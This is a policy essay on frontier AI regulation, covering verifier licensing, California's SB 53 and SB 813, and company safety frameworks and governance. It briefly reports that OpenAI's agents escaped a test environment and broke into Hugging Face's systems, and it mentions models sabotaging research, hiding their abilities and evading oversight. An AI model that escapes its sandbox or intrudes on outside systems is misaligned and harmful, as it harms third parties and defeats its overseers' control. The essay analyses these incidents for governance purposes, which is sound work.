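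Proving that a model failed could be difficult too. If an attack killed 1,000 people, the IVO could reply that the model's expected benefits had outweighed its risk. Even if the Under Secretary revoked the IVO's licence, its clients would lose much less than under Ball's scheme. They would have no safe harbour to lose and would only need to find another IVO.

The legal shield in the bill protects the verifier. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so carelessness would not be enough. The argument for this immunity is that a small organisation might refuse to assess frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt it. But the immunity also means that the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence, and therefore its business.

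### California's voluntary version

California's SB 813 began much closer to Ball's plan. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the law's successive versions, shows how lawmakers removed the safe harbour. At first, the bill would have let a developer defend itself against a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a private body had certified its model. Lawmakers weakened this defence to a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut, and later dropped the presumption too. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

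They also removed a proposed commission and the public safety standard it would have written, and the final law has neither. In the June 2026 version, this "advanced safety standard" would have partly covered whether a system had reached an appropriate level of risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have enough expertise for every use of AI.

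California's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) after considering their expertise, independence and proposed methods. No developer has to hire one. The state has therefore kept the licensing part of a regulatory market without the government-set outcome that Hadfield and Clark wanted. An IVO can assess a biological-weapon risk skilfully, but the law sets no acceptable level of risk to compare the result with.

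AB 1405, which Gov. Gavin Newsom signed on the same day, regulates auditors who check the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct these compliance audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the independence rules. Auditors can't review their own work, and an individual can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version also banned auditors from working for the client for 12 months afterwards, but the final law doesn't. An auditor could therefore accept a job with the client soon after finishing the audit, unless the agency uses its power to add stricter professional standards.

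Later in September, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster, as Asianet Newsable reported.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in Newsom's order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish application requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | Key work done by 1 December 2027 |

The order also led a panel of four experts, including Hadfield, to issue recommendations in November 2026. They proposed compulsory independent testing and a licence that the state could revoke. They also suggested that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers, according to CalMatters. The legislature would have to pass new laws to carry out the compulsory parts, and the FRONTIER Act's bar on new state obligations could block such laws.

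### Who pays and who chooses

The FRONTIER Act requires each very large developer to "retain" an IVO, which normally means choosing and paying it. California lets IVOs accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the results. This prevents bonuses for favourable reports, but a disappointed client can still hire another IVO next time. That threat is serious because there are so few possible clients. An IVO with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

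Evaluators already feel this pressure without any licensing scheme. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. He said this was because they want the labs to keep working with them. This is one person's testimony, and he didn't claim that METR had softened a report. But his testimony is more credible because admitting such pressure is against an evaluator's interest.

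His explanation also suggests that changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would make them less dependent on any one developer's money, but they would still need a developer's permission to test its model. The FRONTIER Act would address this by requiring very large developers to give their IVO access. But as long as developers choose their IVO, it has a reason to please them.

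If the state assigned verifiers to AI companies, that would remove most of the verifiers' reason to be lenient, and good evidence for this comes from another field. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of assignment. Auditors could also measure pollution with a meter and compare it with a legal limit, but no such meter or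 limit exists for catastrophic AI risk.

Assigning verifiers to companies creates a problem for the theory of regulatory markets, because companies could no longer reward a cheaper or better verifier by choosing it. Verifiers could compete for government assignments instead, but then officials would have to judge their quality. Assignment still seems worthwhile for frontier models, since a developer's idea of a better verifier may be a more lenient one.

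Another option is to have only one verifier. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would fund it and a public agency would supervise it. Developers couldn't choose a more lenient verifier, and the industry's money would pay for expert staff. However, every member company would have a seat on the body's board alongside independent directors, so the companies would have influence over every assessment, including assessments of their rivals.

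### The shortage of verifiers

All of these designs need verifiers who can test a frontier model well, and there is no official count of them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter opposing AB 1405 in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing sector "virtually non-existent". These groups had a reason to exaggerate, because a shortage of auditors is an argument against compulsory audits. But supporters also seem to expect a shortage. Anthropic wants public support for new evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act delays the duty to hire an IVO until one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If that licensing took two years, very large developers would have no adequacy assessments for up to three years after the bill passed.

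Section 7 would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report on the market every year. The office would count the licensed IVOs, examine their capacity and independence, and identify barriers to new ones. These reports would reveal any shortage of IVOs but would not directly fix it.

A shortage also makes independence harder to protect. Many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and may own shares in those companies. Ball suggests requiring verifiers' staff to sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards and limiting the share of staff who come from industry. Each rule would shrink an already small pool of candidates. And if there were only two licensed IVOs, the Under Secretary might overlook serious failings in one because the other couldn't take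 on all of its clients.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that frontier AI regulation should resemble the work of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has delegated safety checks, and failures of that delegation are well documented.

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees checked much of the 737 MAX's design while the company paid them. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

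A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work on the software was adequate. In September 2020, the majority staff of the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the staff found no evidence that the company had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure.

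The conflict of interest at Boeing was worse than an independent verification organisation's (IVO's) would be. Boeing's representatives reported to managers inside the company, whereas IVO staff would work for a separate organisation and report directly to the government. The Boeing case is therefore weak evidence against outside verifiers in general.

The lesson about information applies better to IVOs. An IVO can see a developer's records on request, but it can't request an alarming internal test that it has never heard of. The Under Secretary, with a new and probably small office, could also approve an IVO's methods without understanding what they missed. Requiring developers to report worrying results to their IVO without being asked would help.

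Aviation also had a much clearer target. FAA guidance accepts a catastrophic system failure only if it is extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. Boeing's representatives were supposed to check designs against a level of risk that a public regulator had chosen. IVOs would largely have to work out an acceptable level themselves, so the FRONTIER Act would delegate more than the FAA did.

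In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with a law that required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and banned managers from interfering with their work. The FRONTIER Act could similarly require the Under Secretary to approve each IVO's lead assessors, and could penalise developers that pressure them.

### Who fills the four parts

| Part of the requirement | FRONTIER Act, proposed | California's SB 813, enacted but voluntary for developers | Ball's proposal |
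|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Congress defines catastrophic risk; the IVO applies the definition | The IVO and its client decide which risks to assess | The legislature limits the scheme to physical injury and property loss; private bodies choose the specific risks |
| Level that is too high | Congress sets the balance of benefit against risk; the IVO turns it into limits in a plan that the Under Secretary must approve | The law sets no level, so the IVO or its client must choose one | Each private body, through its own standards |
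| Test | The IVO proposes it; the Under Secretary approves it and sets minimum requirements | The IVO proposes it; the state agency considers it when designating the IVO | Each private body |
| Consequence | The IVO recommends corrective action; the developer normally decides; the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency | The developer decides | The private body can end the developer's safe harbour; the developer decides whether to release the model |

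## Laws that hold developers to rules they write themselves

Some laws leave a developer to write its own safety rules and punish it for breaking them. California's SB 53 has worked this way since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027.

### What a framework must cover

The enacted text of SB 53, California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. The computing and $500 million revenue thresholds are the same as in New York's law.

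| Subject | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| Standards and industry best practices | Which ones to use |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where to set them and how to test for them |
| Mitigations | Which safeguards to apply, and how strong they are |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead |
| Outside assessors | Who they are and what they examine |
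| Updates to the framework | What triggers an update, and when a modified model needs a new report |
| Security of unreleased model weights | How to protect them |
| Critical safety incidents | How to identify and respond to them |
| Internal governance | How to make sure staff follow the framework |
| Risk from the developer's own use of its models | How to assess and manage it, including models that evade oversight |

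"Approaches" is a loose word. A developer that rarely uses outside assessors could arguably comply by explaining that it rarely uses them.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. Readers can compare this report with what the company promised, though developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

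### Amendments, penalties and the state's powers

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and can change them at any time. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. No agency has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

The 30-day deadline for publishing changes also creates a gap. A company could weaken its framework on Monday, release a model under the weaker version on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the published version still applied on Tuesday, but the text is unclear on this point. Requiring companies to publish a change before it takes effect would close the gap.

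A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law even if nobody gets hurt. The penalty depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so skipping three promised tests before one release might be one violation or three. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

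Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and he first has to find out about a breach. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations to him. Kodama and Chen point out that California's general whistleblower law protects other employees in the state who report violations to him. Amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its own protections.

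State agencies can do very little to improve a weak framework. Neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the Department of Technology can order a developer to lower its biological-weapon threshold, for example. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, can make regulations only to recognise federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute for California's. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of covered models and developers, but only the legislature can adopt them.

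### Why a vague promise is safer

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, make different promises about biological weapons. Alder commits in its framework to running a trial before every release, in which 40 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task, half of them with the model's help. Birch promises "appropriate testing" in its framework. Each then releases a new model without running a trial.

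The case against Alder is easy to prove because the attorney general needs only the framework and evidence that the trial didn't happen. Alder can argue for a smaller fine, but it can't plausibly claim that it kept its promise. If Alder also announced that it had followed its framework, that statement would be another violation unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

Birch can argue that its new model was so similar to the previous one that the old results were enough. The attorney general would probably need experts to persuade a judge otherwise. But a court could still decide that appropriate testing requires at least some testing. Birch would also have to admit in its release report that it had done no assessment, or else make a false statement, which is also a violation.

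Suppose the attorney general has a 30% chance of discovering the omission and suing for $1 million, and would win 90% of the time against Alder but only 20% of the time against Birch. Alder's expected fine is $270,000 and Birch's is $60,000. Alder's is larger only because it made the more useful promise, so its lawyers have a good reason to recommend Birch's wording next time.

Other pressures can favour precise wording, since customers, employees and European regulators may distrust a vague framework. Easy amendments also make precise wording easier for developers to accept. Alder could have removed the trial from its framework before the release and explained why. That would have weakened its safeguards, but the public would have known about the change.

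### New York and Illinois

New York's version may make it harder to write a framework as vague as Birch's. Kodama and Chen, writing two months before the governor signed the final RAISE Act, described it as requiring more detailed frameworks than California's law. Birch might therefore violate it just by publishing a framework that promises only "appropriate testing", even before skipping any tests. New York's DIGIT office could also specify by regulation how much detail is enough.

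Illinois lawmakers tried to make breaches easier to detect. Their SB 315 provides for yearly compliance audits from 2028, so an auditor would ask Alder for its trial results and quickly learn that there were none. A draft of California's SB 53 included yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law doesn't require any.

Audits would help enforce precise promises, but they would also strengthen the incentive to avoid making them. If an audit raised the chance of discovery and a lawsuit from 30% to 90%, Alder's expected fine would rise to $810,000 and Birch's to $180,000. The advantage of vague wording would grow from $210,000 to $630,000. Lawmakers who want audits should therefore also require frameworks to name their tests and the results that would stop a release, so auditors have something definite to check.

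### What companies have written

Companies' safety policies vary a lot in precision. Some of the best-documented examples come from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the newsletter of the Midas Project. This watchdog group tracks these policies and has accused several companies of breaking them, so the article gives a critic's view.

In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. This limit was unusually easy to check. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the release had no consequences under it. If xAI did the same today under a framework with that limit, the attorney general could ask a court to decide whether the framework exempted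 coding models.

Google's wording is harder to apply. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said it had also done new ones. The increase looks material, but solving abstract puzzles is only weak evidence that a model has become better at helping with weapons, so Google could reasonably argue about what the phrase covers.

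Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy separate and voluntary. According to Gallagher, the compliance document defines levels of risk but doesn't attach binding safeguards to them. This is what one would expect if legal penalties encourage vague writing, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic was vague in order to avoid penalties.

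The voluntary scaling policy may still fall partly under the law. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the attorney general could argue that the policy fits this definition. Anthropic could reply that the law binds it only to the document it published to comply. Even if Anthropic won that argument, the law would bar it from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it was describing.

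The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a ranking by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework. But it recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

Companies also put numbers in their reports on individual models. In one biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model has to find mistakes in 52 laboratory protocols. OpenAI compares the model's score with 36.4%, the 80th-percentile result among 12 scientists with PhDs, and calls this an "indicative" threshold. A figure like this binds a developer in future only if it is also in the developer's framework. Otherwise, the developer can choose another figure for the next model without amending anything.

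### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known complaint under SB 53 was about unclear wording. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

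OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in OpenAI's tests.

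OpenAI conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

It isn't clear how a court would settle this. If the framework were a contract, a judge might interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it. But courts are often reluctant to impose a penalty when a text doesn't clearly forbid the conduct. SB 53 doesn't specify which approach applies. The Legislature directed courts to interpret the act generously, which slightly favours the attorney general. However, the disputed words are in OpenAI's framework, not in the act.

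Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its evidence on autonomy is weak. The company admitted it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on other tests as proxies. Its own card described results from simulated network attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security company Irregular found that the model couldn't solve any of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations. These results fit a model that had become more autonomous but still fell short of OpenAI's standard.

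OpenAI was also more cautious about cyber capability than about autonomy. It treated the model as High risk in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of ability, but for autonomy it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. With tests this uncertain, the choice of what to assume could decide whether the extra safeguards applied, and SB 53 leaves that choice to the developer.

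No ruling on the complaint and no penalty under SB 53 has become public. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California's best-known case against a frontier developer relies on older laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and later served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

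Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman responded that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

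The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers conduct that violates another statute, so SB 53 could still become relevant to the case.

The older laws have two advantages for Bonta. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. He also doesn't need to show that OpenAI broke a specific promise in its framework. A framework might promise only "appropriate" isolation for test environments, and a lawsuit under SB 53 would then face the same difficulty as the one against Birch. But general laws give developers less warning of what they must do, and Bonta could sue over this attack only after it had happened.

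### Should developers write their own rules?

The best argument for SB 53's approach is that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, which is the usual argument for principles over detailed rules. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball has defended the law this way. The GPT-5.3-Codex card supports his argument. OpenAI used to report results on hacking challenges at high school, university and professional level, but now reports only the professional ones because models have improved so much. A statute that named the high school challenges would have made companies keep running a test from which they no longer learned much.

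SB 53 also gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily. A company can still make weak promises, but it now takes a legal risk if it ignores them, and its employees can report it. This is an improvement when the company's framework is precise.

Critics object that nobody outside the company decides whether its rules are strict enough. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer could therefore set a reckless biological threshold and still comply by keeping to it. The adequacy assessments in the proposed FRONTIER Act are meant to catch such thresholds, but California has no compulsory equivalent.

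Commercial pressure makes a weak threshold more likely. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that the policy's old commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But his account, which Gallagher quotes, suggests that even a strict threshold can fail if the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the model has crossed it.

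Gallagher prefers the model of American financial accounting, in which a nonprofit board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision and companies don't write the rules for their own audits. But accountants had decades of experience to draw on, and an AI board would have much less. Until someone can write good common standards, it is reasonable to let developers write their own rules for tests and safeguards, as SB 53 does. It is much harder to justify letting them decide how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values.

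### Who fills the four parts

| Part of the requirement | Who fills it under SB 53 | What the state can do about a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The legislature defines catastrophic risk; developers apply the definition first | The attorney general can challenge a developer's interpretation in court |
| Level that is too high | Each developer, through its own thresholds | The legislature can pass a stricter law; no agency can change the threshold |
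| Test | Each developer | The attorney general can sue if a developer skips a test it promised |
| Consequence | Each developer chooses its safeguards and decides whether to release the model | The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer breaks its own commitment; SB 53 gives no agency the power to block a release |

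## How company boards and safety committees make and change the rules

SB 53 lets large developers set their own thresholds and decide when a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes most of these decisions with advice from safety staff, and the board can intervene. Google DeepMind has named several review groups but has not said which of them can accept a serious risk.

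Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) are the companies' main safety policies, and all three are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under California's law, so OpenAI can change some of its internal rules without amending the text that the state holds it to.

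### Who decides what

| Decision | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the rules | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes | Safety staff draft them; the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes | Not named |
| Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold | The chief executive and the officer, using staff experts' assessment | Leadership, using the advisory group's assessment | Not named |
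| Who approves a release | The chief executive and the officer; in one situation the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve | Leadership; the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Who can amend the rules | The board, after consulting the Trust | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates |
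| Who can waive a rule | Nobody has a general power to; the officer interprets the policy | Leadership can accept remaining risk, and can relax safeguards if a rival has released a dangerous model | The governance function can accept remaining risk |
| Who hears about it | The board and the Trust after each decision; at least 200 employees see the full risk report; the public sees a redacted one | The board committee; the public, through reports on major models | Government authorities, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

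Google's column is vague because its framework is vague about governance. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph that describes responsibilities as "clearly defined" but does not define them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on the Frontier Risk blog, calls the section thin.

Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) names a Launch Review forum that approves Google DeepMind's model releases, and an AGI Futures Council that includes senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which its chief operating officer co-chairs. The Launch Review forum is probably the "appropriate governance function" for most releases, but the framework doesn't confirm this. If a model did serious harm, outsiders wouldn't know whether a middle manager or an Alphabet director had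 accepted the risk.

### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who carries out Anthropic's policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy and decides what its unclear wording means. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a report on the risks from its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do with the models. After deciding, they send the decision, the report and the criticisms to the board and the Trust. Sending the criticisms is a good rule, because directors who saw only the final report might never learn that staff had disagreed.

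The reports show how much judgment is involved. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that expected harm from known misalignment (model behaviour its developers didn't intend) "is low". It calls some other kinds of misalignment "somewhat unlikely". The chief executive and the officer have to decide whether these risks are acceptable.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is to choose some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed it to choose a majority of them over time. The board must consult the Trust before amending the scaling policy, but doesn't need its consent. In April 2026, Anthropic also let the trustees demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

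The Trust can veto a release only when what Anthropic calls a *marginal risk* argument plays "a major role" in the decision. For example, Anthropic might argue for releasing a model that could give real help with a biological weapon on the grounds that a competitor's model already gives similar help. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the risk report.

The executives who want the release also approve that report's wording, so they can influence whether the argument looks major. They could base the case mainly on strong safeguards and mention competitors in two paragraphs. The directors and trustees would still see the report and could object, but perhaps only after the release.

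Some outsiders have doubted the Trust from the beginning, including a commenter on the 2023 forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* who predicted that it wouldn't be a meaningful check in practice. Anthropic said that year that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The doubters may underestimate the power to choose directors, since directors can replace a chief executive, but that process is too slow to be much use against a release planned for the following week.

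### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, recommends safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, approves or rejects its recommendations, so the group's members are advising someone they work for.

The Safety and Security Committee has more independence. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member when the board created the committee in May 2024 but left it that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee oversees leadership's decisions, and the framework allows the board to reverse them.

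OpenAI strengthened the committee in October 2025, when it reorganised its business and needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company, now a public benefit corporation, and the committee stayed part of the Foundation's board. The agreements with the two states record several protections:

- The committee can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.
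- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings.

These commitments are firmer than the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI made them to public officials and can't simply rewrite them. The committee can also act when a rule is too weak, for instance by stopping a model that stays just below a badly chosen biological threshold.

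The committee's independence has limits. When OpenAI signed the agreements, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, so the committee's other members were overseeing a company they helped to run. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before any release. The committee could probably use its general power to require safety measures inside the company, but only if it knew what was happening there.

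OpenAI's history also shows that a legal power can be hard to use. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The dispute wasn't clearly about a safety rule, but any director will now remember it when considering whether to overrule the chief executive.

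### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. An earlier version of its policy let the company use interim measures to reduce the risk if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. The promise still committed Anthropic to an acceptable level of risk, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also cited the lack of agreement about federal regulation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

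Two commitments to delay remain. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic loses its significant lead |
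| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs |

Suppose that Anthropic, a careful competitor and a careless one are all about to build such a model. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and one competitor hasn't contained the risk. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases, but the rewritten policy doesn't require it to stop, as the earlier version did. If Anthropic went ahead by arguing that the careless company would do so anyway, the board and the Trust would have to approve.

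Under a rule from 2023, amendments to Anthropic's policy needed approval from the board, which had to consult the Trust first. Anthropic's changelog doesn't record how the directors voted or what the trustees advised, so outsiders can't tell whether the board approved a change over the Trust's objection.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change openly but argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on. In a second post, thezvi noted that Anthropic can also change the new policy at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more positive about the new risk reports, which let Anthropic say publicly that the industry's risk is too high even when Anthropic itself decides to proceed.

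Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, since one company's pause might achieve little. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it was worried about had "not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge before keeping it required a large sacrifice, so nobody learned whether the board would have enforced it. Announcing the change in advance was still better than abandoning the pledge in the middle of a release.

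### Changing a threshold as models approach it

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The July version changed the definition of "highly capable". That definition determines when the commitments to delay apply and when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report.

The change concerns what counts as doubling the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing normally make AI development nine times more effective in a year. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the normal figure to three, but AI research tools brought it back up to nine. The tools would have doubled the pace, because 3 × 3 = 9. Under the July version, this wouldn't cross the threshold, because overall progress would be no faster than normal.

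Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend doesn't count. This is a sensible reading, but Anthropic was close to the threshold when it decided what the threshold meant, and it chose the interpretation that is harder to meet.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one set of security protections had to stop. Eight days later, it introduced those protections for Claude Opus 4. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. It had good arguments for both changes, saying that few employees could steal a model and that rushing tests made them worse.

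Not every amendment weakened the policy, since one gave the Trust its new powers over outside reviews. Anthropic also sets itself public goals, which it can change but must report on. In October 2026, it announced that it had met one of these almost three months early by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapon safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme combined, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

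### Exceptions for what competitors do

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have competitor exceptions. If another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other company's. Google DeepMind can consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already available, because its own release would then add little risk.

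Each company could be right that its own release adds little risk while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose the first model with weak biological safeguards creates a 1% chance of an attack each year. A second such model might add only 0.3 percentage points, because most would-be attackers could already use the first, and a third might add 0.2. The second and third companies could both call their contribution small, but together they would have raised the risk by half, to 1.5%.

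These exceptions also give a lot of influence to the least careful developer. Its decision to release a dangerous model can loosen the rules at three other companies, even if none of their boards chose a higher level of risk in advance. Of the three policies, Anthropic's protects against this best because it requires a vote by the board and the Trust, so somebody at least has to accept the higher risk explicitly.

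### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

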